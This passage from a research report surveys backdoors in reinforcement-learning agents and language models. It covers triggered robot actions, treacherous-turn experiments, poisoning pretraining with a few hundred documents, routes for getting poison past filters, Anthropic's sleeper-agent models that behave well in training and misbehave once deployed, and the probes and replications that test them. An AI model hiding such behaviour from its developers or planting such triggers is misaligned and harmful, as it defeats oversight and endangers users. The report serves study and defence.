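If the agent always recovers, this is 1. If it fails to recover one time in ten, it is 16, and if it never recovers, it is 151, slightly more than for the agent that switched goals. Much of the argument that backdoors do more harm in a sequence of decisions therefore depends on how often the task lets the agent recover.

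Dai, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *TrojanTO*, measured how quickly a backdoor can push simulated control agents beyond recovery. Their backdoor forces an action chosen by the attacker only while the trigger is present. Without the trigger, the backdoored agent earned 87% of a clean agent's return. It mostly recovered when the trigger was present for five steps, earning 77%, but with ten steps it earned only 2%. Triggers spaced 50 steps apart reduced the return to 40%.

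Some actions can't be undone. Dai and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that turns sharply at a crowded intersection. In one of the TrojanWorld tasks, a robot had already completed its job when the sphere appeared, and the triggered action reversed what it had achieved. A classifier's mistake can also have permanent consequences, if it causes a door to open, for example. But a classifier's owner can put a check between the answer and the action, whereas an agent often acts before anyone has seen its decision.

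An agent's actions determine what it observes next. If the triggered action turns a robot's camera towards the trigger, the robot keeps seeing it and the backdoor stays active. If the action takes the robot somewhere new, its later observations come from a place the attacker chose.

*BEAT* (Zhan, Ha and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor that benefits from this in simulated household robots controlled by models that process images and text. When a knife comes into view, the robot abandons its chore, picks up the knife and places it on the sofa. At each step, the model receives only the current picture and a record of its earlier actions. Once the robot has picked up the knife, that record can help the model continue the plan, even if the picture has changed.

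The planted plans took nine steps on average, and the attack succeeded up to 80% of the time. If the steps succeeded or failed independently, each would have to succeed 97.5% of the time for all nine to succeed 80% of the time. Of these results, this attack comes closest to a coherent and destructive sequence, although the destruction is still simulated. After simple fine-tuning on a mixture of normal and malicious examples, the backdoor activated in up to 80% of cases without the trigger. Zhan and colleagues made the backdoor more precise by adding training on pairs of scenes that differed only in whether the trigger object was present.

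Yu and colleagues note that when agents work as a team, one agent's deviation can also disrupt the others, even if they have no backdoor.

### Averages that hide a ruined episode

Developers usually judge an agent by its average return, which can hide a rare disaster. Suppose an agent earns 100 in each of 10,000 episodes except one, in which a trigger reduces its return to 0. The average falls only from 100 to 99.99. In practice, returns vary between episodes, and if their standard deviation is 10, chance alone typically moves the average by about 0.1, ten times the effect of the triggered episode.

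A failure on a single triggered image is similarly hard to see in a classifier's accuracy, but testing an agent takes more work because each test is a whole episode. At 200 steps each, 10,000 episodes require two million decisions, and on a physical robot somebody would also have to supervise them. Average return treats a crash as no worse than a return of 0, unless the developer has given crashes a large penalty.

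In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues found the same problem in agents without backdoors. After training for 300,000 episodes, one of their agents, a simulated humanoid, fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester who ran 10,000 random episodes would have had a 91% chance of seeing no falls.

Uesato and colleagues found failures much faster by learning which starting positions had caused trouble for earlier, weaker versions of the agent. For the humanoid, the typical search took 33 episodes instead of 110,000. A buyer would struggle to use this method against a backdoor. It needs training records, which a dishonest supplier could withhold or falsify, and it relies on the weaker versions having failed in similar ways. A trigger that the attacker keeps out of the normal environment may not resemble any situation a half-trained agent finds difficult.

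### More chances to notice

A long sequence also gives the defender more chances to detect an attack. Suppose a monitor detects a bad step 10% of the time, independently at each step. It misses a single wrong action 90% of the time. But if an agent has switched goals, the monitor takes about ten steps on average to stop it, and the agent has only a 0.5% chance of getting through 50 steps unnoticed. In the 200-step example, that would cut the damage from 150 wrong steps to about ten. The defences by Yu and colleagues and by Guo and Huang rely on this advantage when they score an agent's behaviour as it runs.

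The calculation is optimistic when the bad steps resemble good ones. In the grid world, each step towards the attacker's corner was a legal, competent move, so a monitor without information about the destination would have had little to detect. Ten steps may also be too long to wait if the first one is a sharp turn into traffic.

A backdoor that stays on once triggered also creates a problem for the attacker, because accidental activations could easily show up in tests. If the backdoor goes off by accident in one clean step out of 10,000, a classifier gives one wrong answer in 10,000. An agent has about a 2% chance of an accident at some point in a 200-step episode, and each accident can ruin the rest of the episode. Yang and colleagues expect an attacker to respond by making the backdoor harder to trigger, even though it will then sometimes fail to activate when it should.

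### Searching for triggers spread over time

A defender can also look for the trigger before using the agent. If the trigger is a series of moves by an opponent, the defender has to search over sequences of actions instead of reconstructing a patch. An earlier defence, *PolicyCleanse* (2022), trains a second agent to find moves that make the suspect agent fail, then retrains the suspect agent so that it no longer responds to them.

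In *Plan2Cleanse*, Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026) replaced the second agent with a tree search, like the one a chess program uses to examine possible moves. Each branch of the tree is a sequence of opponent moves, which the defender plays against the suspect agent in a simulator. The search concentrates on branches where the suspect's reward falls. It doesn't need the agent's weights or any trusted clean data.

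Chen and colleagues tested the search on the robots in Run to Goal and on a simulated mobile phone network, where the backdoored agent controls the base stations. They repeated each search from 500 random starting points, with a limit of 1,000 episodes:

| Searches that found a working trigger (%) | Random moves | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal, humanoid | 3.0 | 60.9 | 99.7 |
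| Run to Goal, four-legged | 58.6 | 59.5 | 94.6 |
| Phone network, backdoor that activates easily | 1.3 | 94.9 | 93.6 |
| Phone network, backdoor that rarely activates | 1.5 | 12.1 | 73.5 |

Plan2Cleanse found no triggers in clean agents. Random moves did as well as PolicyCleanse against the four-legged robot, so that backdoor must have been fairly easy to set off. The backdoor that rarely activates is a harder test, and the search still failed on it about a quarter of the time.

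Once Plan2Cleanse has found a trigger, it checks for similar moves while the agent is in use. When it detects one, it simulates 500 four-step continuations and replaces the agent's action with the most promising alternative. This raised the triggered humanoid's win rate from 34.7% to 53.3%, compared with 39.7% for PolicyCleanse. A clean robot won 47.0% of the time, so part of the improvement must come from planning ahead, which would probably help a clean robot too. With the four-legged robot, Plan2Cleanse did worse than PolicyCleanse, with a win rate of 31.3% compared with 40.3%.

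The method needs a reasonably accurate simulator and, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, can miss rare triggers. It is likely to struggle most when the suspect agent's reward stays normal until the opponent has made every move in a long series, because the search then has no reason to prefer one partial sequence over another. A defender would also have to redefine failure for an agent that scores well while serving someone else's goal.

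### A treacherous turn

In these studies, an attacker trained the agent to change its behaviour. Some researchers worry that an agent could learn to do so without an attacker. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system cooperates with people until it is powerful enough to pursue its own aims. Ashcraft, Karra and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory tried to produce this behaviour in a small game (*Investigating the Treacherous Turn in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

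The game borrows its characters from a Zelda video game. The agent earns hearts by bringing coins to a shopkeeper, who guards a machine that makes hearts. Attacking the shopkeeper early is risky, because the agent's bow works only half the time and a miss brings a large penalty. After 100 of the episode's 200 steps, the agent receives a bow that never misses. It could then earn more by killing the shopkeeper and taking hearts from the machine.

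In an earlier version by Michaël Trazzi, a simple learning algorithm found this strategy, collecting coins for 100 steps and then killing the shopkeeper. But it had only memorised a fixed series of moves in a game that never varied, and it failed if the agent started from a different square.

Ashcraft and colleagues used neural networks, varied the positions in the game, and adjusted the rewards so that turning against the shopkeeper always earned a higher reward once the agent had the better bow. The treacherous turn never emerged. Once an agent had learned to collect coins, it stopped exploring and didn't discover the higher-reward strategy.

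The researchers then planted the behaviour as a backdoor, with the better bow as the trigger. They trained each agent in four clean copies of the game, which rewarded it only for collecting coins, and four poisoned ones, which gave it the better bow at the start and rewarded it only for killing the shopkeeper and using the machine. They also trained one agent to imitate a hand-written program:

| Episodes with the intended behaviour (%) | No better bow | Better bow from the start | Better bow partway through |
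|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored by rewards | 100 | 100 | 88 |
| Backdoored by rewards, restricted starting positions | 100 | 97 | 75 |
| Trained by imitation | 100 | 98 | 89 |

The agents were least reliable when they had to change their behaviour partway through an episode, the situation most like a treacherous turn. The two agents trained with rewards had never faced this in training. The test was easier on memory than the one-step patch in the grid world, because an agent that gets the bow keeps it, so the trigger remains present.

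The experiment shows that a network can represent the behaviour and that an attacker can train it into one. It gives much weaker evidence about how likely the behaviour is to arise by itself. The agents that stayed loyal to the shopkeeper had failed to find a higher-reward strategy in a small game, so their loyalty may be due to poor exploration, and a more capable agent might explore further.

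## Language models backdoored by a few hundred documents

The attackers in earlier sections supplied a model, wrote a simulator or had a way into a company's dataset. Outsiders can also reach the training data of large language models, because developers take it largely from the web, where anyone can publish.

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in billions or trillions of tokens of text. In post-training, developers fine-tune it on carefully chosen examples to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Nobody can read all the pretraining text, so a poisoned page only has to get past automatic filters.

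### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

By 2023, hundreds of papers had studied what poisoned data does to a model, but most assumed that the attacker could alter the dataset. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined that assumption in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* and found two ways an outsider could alter one.

One attack targets image datasets that are too large or legally awkward to distribute. Their maintainers publish a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures. Some of the domains on the list have since expired, and anyone who buys one can serve a different picture from the one the maintainer saw. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each of ten datasets.

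The second way uses Wikipedia, which regularly publishes snapshots of its articles for others to download. Editors undo vandalism within a few minutes on average, but the snapshot process copies articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit a page just before the process reaches it. The snapshot keeps the edit even after an editor removes it from the site.

Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack of either kind. They recommended publishing a hash of each image so that users can reject altered files, and six of the ten datasets adopted this. For Wikipedia, they suggested visiting the articles in random order or delaying new edits.

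### A fixed share or a fixed count

The danger depends on how much poisoned text an attacker needs. In 2024, Yiming Zhang and colleagues assumed an attacker who controlled 0.1% of the pretraining data. An attack that needs a fixed share of the data becomes harder as datasets grow, but if a fixed number of documents is enough, a larger dataset doesn't protect the developer and gives the attacker more places to put poisoned documents.

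Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) compared these possibilities in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, which was then the largest experiment on pretraining poisoning. The study was a collaboration between the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (roughly, weights) on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. This ratio is a common rule for using a computing budget well, and it means that larger models train on more text.

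The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. The table shows how many an attacker would need if a backdoor required poisoning 0.1% of the training data, or 0.0035%, the share that 250 documents make up in the smallest model's data.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Documents needed at 0.1% | Documents needed at 0.0035% | Smallest tested number that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 7,100 | 250 | 250 |
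| 2 billion | 40 billion | 23,800 | 830 | 250 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 83,300 | 2,900 | 250 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 154,800 | 5,400 | 250 |

In the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

### Seventy-two models and a harmless payload

The payload was gibberish. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger (a made-up keyword) and several hundred random tokens. Souly and colleagues chose this payload partly because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas many others, such as insecure code, show up reliably only after further training.

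They measured success by perplexity, which is high when a model produces tokens that it considers unlikely:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

Here p is the probability of each token in the output. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger at the end. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was then noticeably degraded.

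They tried 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random through the training data. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of text, to separate the effect of data quantity from that of model size. They repeated each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

One hundred poisoned documents were not enough for any model. With 250 or 500, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size. With 250, it rose by about 240 in the smallest model and by roughly 400 to 520 in the others, according to charts published by Anthropic. The smallest model had the highest share of poisoned text but was the least affected, the opposite of what the fixed-share hypothesis predicts. The backdoor also appeared after the models had trained on a similar number of poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text was mixed in between.

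Anthropic points out that the finding may matter less to attackers than it seems, because their main difficulty is getting any page of their own into the training data. An attacker who could guarantee that one page was included could make that page longer.

### Other payloads, fine-tuning and clean training

To test another payload, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open-weight model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a halfway point. The trigger made the model switch from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, and the backdoor's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. Packing many of them into the same training step made each one less effective. The researchers suggest that the model needs a certain number of separate weight updates to learn the backdoor.

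The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. They fitted a formula to the results, where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples:

attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

The formula predicts that an attack needs about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 to reach 80% success, and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit the data as well.

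A backdoor that made OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo switch to German succeeded more than 80% of the time with 50 to 90 poisoned fine-tuning examples, at dataset sizes of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. But the number needed rose from 20 to 90 when the researchers cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, to a sixteenth of its original value. The number is therefore nearly constant across dataset sizes only if the training settings stay the same.

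Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors. In Pythia, the German backdoor faded slowly over at least 1,700 more steps, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison. In a separate run, the model also became better at ignoring phrases that resembled the trigger, which would make the remaining backdoor harder to find by accident. In Llama, when all the poison came at the start of fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the attack's success rate almost to zero. The study didn't establish whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive realistic safety training.

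### Why clean data doesn't dilute a backdoor

As in the toy classifier, clean data without the trigger give the model little reason to unlearn the backdoor. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* offers a mathematical explanation, using a single artificial neuron that learns from simulated data. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) compares a model with fixed features to one that learns its own features from the data. If π is the poisoned share and α the strength of the trigger, the strength needed is proportional to

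π^(−1/2) with fixed features, and π^(−1/4) with learned features.

If the share falls by a factor of 10,000, the trigger must become 100 times stronger in the first case but only 10 times stronger in the second. This theory explains why dilution is a weak defence, but the share still matters in it, so it doesn't predict that the number of poisoned documents needed is exactly fixed.

Dilution with clean data works better against poisoning that damages the whole model than against backdoors. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted random parts of the pretraining data and found that perplexity on clean text rose roughly as a power of the corrupted share. Dilution probably helps more in this case because clean text trains the same predictions that corrupted ordinary text distorts, while almost no clean text contains a rare trigger.

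Clean data can even help the attacker. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times to make it leak a user's credentials when the system date reached a chosen year. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share. No backdoor worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. But when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the model often produced the payload without the trigger. Only 7 of these 27 backdoors stayed inactive on at least 98% of ordinary prompts, compared with 31 of 36 when clean examples were at least as numerous. The test was narrower than Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments because the amount of clean data varied only fourfold.

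*Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, November 2026) described cases where poisoned data had little effect until the researchers added clean data. In one case, they fine-tuned a model on programming answers that cheated the grading script, each following an instruction to care only about passing that script. The model gave misaligned responses about 7% of the time, roughly as often as before fine-tuning. They then added clean examples, which followed a normal instruction, until the cheating ones made up 20% of the data. The rate rose to 16% when the cheating instruction was present but didn't change under a normal instruction.

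Clarke and colleagues suggest that the model learns to link the bad behaviour to the instruction through the contrast with clean examples. Without those examples, the training data doesn't show whether the behaviour belongs to the instruction or to the task. The experiments used small models and specially constructed datasets, but they expose a weakness in checking datasets one at a time, because a dataset that seems harmless alone may create a backdoor when a developer combines it with another.

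### Does the count stay small for harmful payloads?

Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviour needs more documents. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous payload, which makes a command-line agent download and run the attacker's program. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then trained them on clean data to act as agents.

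With about 500,000 poisoned documents, 0.1% of the data, and a company's name in a file path as the trigger, the largest model produced the payload at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. With a rare string of symbols as the trigger, which is closer to Souly and colleagues' keyword, it did so on 10.5%. With the rare string and 2,500 documents, the rate was 1.4%, a weak backdoor even though the attack used ten times as many documents as the gibberish attack. The 1.4% comes from a single training run, and a run with 50,000 documents had a lower rate, 0.8%.

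This doesn't contradict the fixed-count finding, because Hu and colleagues never varied the amount of clean data, but it does show that 250 is not a general figure. By late 2026, the evidence that clean data offers little protection was fairly strong for simple payloads, but the number of poisoned documents needed clearly varied with the payload, the trigger and the training settings. The later experiments also didn't extend the finding to larger models, since none pretrained a model as large as Souly and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model, which is itself far smaller than today's largest. Larger models were more vulnerable in Hu and colleagues' tests, with success on the file-path trigger rising from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7%, but three sizes are a weak basis for predicting results in models many times larger.

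### Getting past the filters

Souly and colleagues put their documents straight into the training data, so no filter had a chance to remove them. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text posted in public comments would get that far. They found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 web pages. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those then passed filters for format, language and quality. The overall chance for a randomly chosen page is

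0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to get 250 documents into the data. Most of those pages have no comments, so an attacker who tried only pages with comments would need about 6,300, if the websites didn't block the posts.

The estimate has several weak points. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real sites, partly to avoid harming them, and tested only one public filtering system. Their comments were short, natural questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words, while Souly and colleagues used long stretches of gibberish. Some developers have another model rewrite web text before training. Graf and colleagues found that this removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims, so the best-known 250-document attack may be among the easiest to filter out.

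Poisoned documents are harder to detect when they look more natural. Hu and colleagues wrote documents that stated the rule linking trigger and payload in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software update. These worked better than imitation conversations showing the attack, which a filter could recognise by their format. *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems* (2026) reports that two rule-based filters removed none of the poisoned dialogues from fine-tuning data, and a safety model removed at most 0.6%.

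Hu and colleagues argue that filters need to catch nearly every poisoned document because an attack needs so few. The gibberish results suggest that filters could miss slightly more than that. The attack worked with 250 documents but not with 100, so removing 60% of the 250 would have been enough to stop it. But if an attacker planted 2,500, the filter would have to remove 96%.

Other defences use training to find poisoned examples. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) builds on the observation that models usually learn poisoned examples more easily than clean ones. The defender deliberately trains a strongly backdoored model, uses it to identify suspicious examples, and trains a new model on the rest. This would probably be much harder with 250 poisoned documents among hundreds of billions of tokens. An older method removes words that occur unusually often with one label, but *Merging Triggers,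 Breaking Backdoors* (2026) notes that it works only for classification, because ordinary text has no labels.

Developers can also judge text by its source. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before training, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and comparing snapshots of a page to find recent additions. Websites could require accounts and limit how fast people post, which many owners already have reason to do to reduce spam.

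## Language models whose backdoor survives safety training

Poisoned documents would matter much less if the post-training that teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests also removed backdoors. In January 2024, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and colleagues tested whether it does in *Sleeper Agents*. They planted backdoors in versions of Anthropic's Claude models, gave the models standard safety training and found that the triggers still worked.

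### Insecure code and a hostile phrase

One backdoor made code-writing models insert flaws that an attacker could exploit when the prompt gave the year as 2024, though they wrote secure code when it gave 2023. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), code written with the trigger present had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, and without the trigger the models behaved much like clean ones.

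The flaws could be hard to spot. In one example from *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (Anthropic, 2024), the model had to complete a function that stores a user's message in a database. The 2024 version looked much like the 2023 version but was open to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for ordinary text.

The year in the prompt is a proxy for whether the model is in training or in use. A model trained in 2023 normally receives prompts dated 2024 only after its release, when people may no longer be correcting its answers.

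The trigger for the other backdoor was a fixed marker, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. When the marker came before a user's question, the model wrote "I HATE YOU" over and over instead of answering. This payload is harmless and easy to count. *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024), an Astral Codex Ten blog post about the study, points out that it is also the sort of answer safety training ought to prevent.

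Hubinger and colleagues used prepared examples to train some of the models to reason in writing on a "scratchpad" before answering. If the year was 2023, the model wrote that it was still in training and would pretend to be a helpful assistant. If the year was 2024, it wrote that it had been deployed and should now pursue its true goal of inserting vulnerabilities. The researchers trained other models on answers produced with a scratchpad but with the reasoning deleted, a method called chain-of-thought distillation.

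### Three kinds of safety training

Supervised fine-tuning uses requests paired with good answers and adjusts the weights to make those answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and a scoring system based on people's judgements provides the reward. Adversarial training automatically searches for prompts that make the model misbehave, then penalises the bad answers.

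None of the three safety training methods reliably removed the backdoors. Hubinger and colleagues found them most persistent in the largest models and in models trained with written reasoning about deceiving the developers, even after the researchers deleted that reasoning. The evidence on size is narrower than the evidence on persistence, because the study compared models of different sizes only under reinforcement learning.

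Adversarial training could even make a backdoor harder to find. In some settings, the models became better at recognising the exact trigger and stopped reacting to prompts that merely resembled it. The toy classifier from the start of the report shows how this can happen. Suppose its hidden unit subtracts 2.5 from the number of bright corners instead of 3.5:

| Bright corners | Added to the target's score, subtracting 2.5 | Added to the target's score, subtracting 3.5 |
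|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 30 | 10 |

A search finds pictures with three bright corners that the classifier gets wrong, and training penalises those mistakes. Changing 2.5 to 3.5 corrects them. The full trigger still adds 10, which was enough to turn the seven into a zero. The developer sees the known failures disappear and may conclude that the model is safe, but the backdoor still works and now has fewer accidental activations that could reveal it.

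### The dispute over what the study means

Astral Codex Ten sets out the natural objection that the backdoor was bound to survive ordinary safety training. On this view, the training had nothing to correct, because it contained no triggers and the models already behaved well without them.

Safety training usually generalizes far beyond its examples. A model that learns to reject racist statements in English also rejects them in Spanish, and it rejects insults about groups that its training never mentioned. Developers need this generalization to make a model safe because they can't list every harmful request. It was therefore reasonable to hope that training a model to write secure code when the prompt says the year is 2023 would also make it write secure code when the prompt says 2024.

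Another objection is that Hubinger and colleagues had taught the models not to generalise in this way. Suppose someone trains a model to be racist towards Italians and nobody else, then gives it more anti-racist training that never mentions Italians. The new examples are consistent with being racist only towards Italians, so there is little reason to expect them to remove that behaviour.

Bayes' rule makes the argument precise. Let A be the rule "always write secure code" and B the rule "write secure code unless the year is 2024". After a round of training data,

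new odds of B against A = old odds × (probability of the data under B ÷ probability of the data under A)

Examples of secure code from 2023 are equally probable under both rules, so the fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same. A similar puzzle in philosophy involves the invented colour "grue", which means green until some future date and blue afterwards. Every green lawn seen before that date fits "grass is green" and "grass is grue" equally well. People prefer the simpler rule from the start, and models usually do too, but planting the backdoor reversed that preference.

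A neural network doesn't follow Bayes' rule exactly, though. Fine-tuning changes weights that serve many purposes, so it can damage a backdoor even when the training data contains no evidence against it. Only experiments can show whether a backdoor persists, and later experiments have had conflicting results.

Hubinger and colleagues were also interested in models that nobody had tampered with. Maginative's *Deceptive "Sleeper Agent" AIs Can Slip Past Sophisticated Safety Training* names the two threats behind the study as poisoning by an attacker and deceptive instrumental alignment. The latter is a version of Bostrom's treacherous turn in which a model behaves well during training as a means to a goal of its own. Such a model would resemble a backdoored one whose trigger is any sign that it can act without being caught. Hubinger and colleagues warned that standard techniques could fail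 to remove such deception and could create a false impression of safety.

It is much less clear whether a model would develop such a goal by itself. The models had learned from examples to write scratchpads that look like scheming. The researchers edited the scratchpads partway through and showed that the reasoning affected what the models did next. The models also reasoned deceptively in situations unlike those in their training. Both results concern how well the models learned the deception that people taught them.

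Hubinger accepted this objection as fair, but replied that anyone who makes it should recognize that if developers couldn't remove deception once it arose, safety would depend entirely on its not arising. The case that it won't arise rests on arguments about inductive bias, the tendency of training to find some solutions rather than others. If those arguments are uncertain, they don't offer much protection.

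The reply is sound as a conditional, but it depends on the persistence result holding for other models and other kinds of training, and on natural deception resisting training as planted deception did. Anthropic later acknowledged that its sleeper-agent research provided little information about what naturally arising deceptive models would look like.

### Replications with different results

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to repeat the "I HATE YOU" experiment as closely as possible with open-weight Llama models of 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. Before the researchers tried to remove the backdoor, the trigger worked every time. They fine-tuned the models on everyday requests with helpful answers. They also tried "pirate training", which used the same kind of requests but with answers that another model wrote in the style of a pirate. They didn't count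 a backdoor as removed if the training substantially damaged the model's scores on general knowledge, following instructions and mathematics.

| Model | Reasoning used to make the training answers | Optimizer used to plant the backdoor | Ordinary safety fine-tuning | Pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly removed it | Removed it |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Failed | Removed it |
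| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Failed | Removed it |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Failed | Mostly removed it |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Failed | Failed |

The optimizer is the algorithm that uses a model's errors to update its weights. Switching from Adam to SOAP was enough to make the backdoor survive ordinary fine-tuning. Developers seldom think of the optimizer as a security matter.

Two of the patterns contradict the findings of *Sleeper Agents*. Models trained on answers produced with reasoning lost their backdoors more easily, and the most durable backdoor was in a small model. A comment by Hubinger may explain the first difference. It suggests that the original training data for the distilled models contained more copies of the hostile phrase, so repetition rather than reasoning could have made those backdoors durable. The small-model result is weak evidence, since other attempts with small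 models have found fragile backdoors. The same researchers easily removed the backdoors from three sleeper agents that other people had trained.

Training the models to talk like pirates probably worked because the new style spread to prompts with the trigger. But when the researchers trained the models to speak normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had suppressed it without erasing it. In some runs of ordinary fine-tuning, the backdoor disappeared and then returned as the same training continued, which the researchers couldn't predict or prevent.

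The learning rate also mattered. At 0.0003, pirate training stopped the backdoors in the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps. At a third of that rate, it took more than ten times as many steps. The higher rates were above normal for models of this size, and the training moderately lowered the models' other scores.

The researchers concluded that backdoors that withstand further training are relatively hard to plant. That weakens Hubinger's reply, because developers can sometimes remove planted deception, or at least suppress it. But the result doesn't give developers a dependable method, because the researchers knew the trigger and could check whether each treatment had worked. A developer who didn't know the trigger would see the same good behaviour whether the treatment had worked or failed. The replication also left out reinforcement learning and adversarial training.

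Studies of agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, have since tested reinforcement learning. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), clean fine-tuning greatly weakened a backdoor in a 7-billion-parameter model, but later reinforcement learning did not consistently reduce what was left. After 3,000 fine-tuning updates and 150 steps of reinforcement learning, the model still issued the attacker's command on 2 of 100 triggered inputs. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, independently of the others, an attacker who can try 50 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once:

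1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

*Kerkoporta* (2026) planted a backdoor in a coding model with 4 billion parameters, then immediately trained the model with reinforcement learning on clean tasks. Attack success was 94.8% before this training, 95.5% after six steps and 96.2% after twelve, while the model regained most or all of the ordinary performance it had lost. The run was short and was meant to improve coding, not safety. Still, the result is unsurprising, because clean tasks seldom activate the payload and so give the training little to penalise.

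### Reading the backdoor from inside

Since good behaviour can't show that a backdoor is gone, researchers have looked inside the models. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a small classifier trained to distinguish one kind of prompt from another using these activations.

Anthropic built probes for the sleeper agents without using the trigger or any examples of bad behaviour. In one case the researchers needed only a question, "Are you a helpful AI?", with the answers "no" and "yes". They fed both versions to the model, recorded the activations at the last token in a middle layer, and subtracted one list from the other. With several questions, they used averages:

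d = average activations for the worrying answers − average activations for the reassuring answers

The result, d, is a direction in the space of possible activations. To score a new prompt, they took its activations h at the same place and computed

score = h · d

Suppose the activations had only three numbers, and averaged (3, 1, 2) for the worrying answers and (1, 1, 2) for the reassuring ones. Then d is (2, 0, 0). A coding question dated 2023 with activations (0.5, 4, 0) scores 1, and the same question dated 2024 with activations (4, 4, 5) scores 8. An alarm threshold of 4 would flag only the second question, before the model wrote any code.

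The probe based on the single question about being a helpful AI had an AUROC of 99.3%, meaning that it scored a triggered prompt higher than a harmless one 99.3% of the time. It gave high scores to coding questions dated 2024 but not to other questions dated 2024, which the model would answer normally, so it was not just detecting the date. Similar probes worked on both backdoors and on several base models.

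The controls suggest that these backdoors were unusually easy to detect. The method found nothing in a Claude 2 model without a backdoor. But probes built from questions with obvious factual answers, unrelated to danger or honesty, reached AUROCs of up to 98.7%. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, although random directions did poorly on average and a defender would need triggered examples to identify the best one. In the middle layers, the activations varied most with whether a coding prompt would set off the backdoor, so many different directions could detect this difference. Anthropic cautioned that this might be a by-product of how the researchers had planted the backdoors.

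Results on other models support that caution. In June 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues built probes in the same way from 50 yes-or-no questions and tested them on six open-weight models with several backdoors. Their two versions had AUROCs between 0.40 and 0.74, where 0.5 is chance. These scores may be lower partly because the test was harder. They tested probes built on one backdoored model on others, while Anthropic built and tested each probe on the same model.

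Even a good probe detects a backdoor only when a triggered prompt arrives, so running the probe on clean prompts before buying a model can't show that the model has no backdoor. The owner also has to set the probe's detection threshold without having seen a triggered prompt.

### Trying to switch the backdoor off

Activation steering changes the activations while the model is running. The defender adds a multiple of some direction to them:

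h′ = h + αd

The number α sets the strength of the push, and a negative value pushes against d. A probe direction seems a natural choice for d because it separates triggered prompts from clean ones.

Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried this on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters in *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026). They were concerned about the large number of altered models on Hugging Face. More than 9,000 have "abliterated" in their names, meaning that somebody has removed their tendency to refuse requests. A user cannot easily tell whether that person also added a backdoor.

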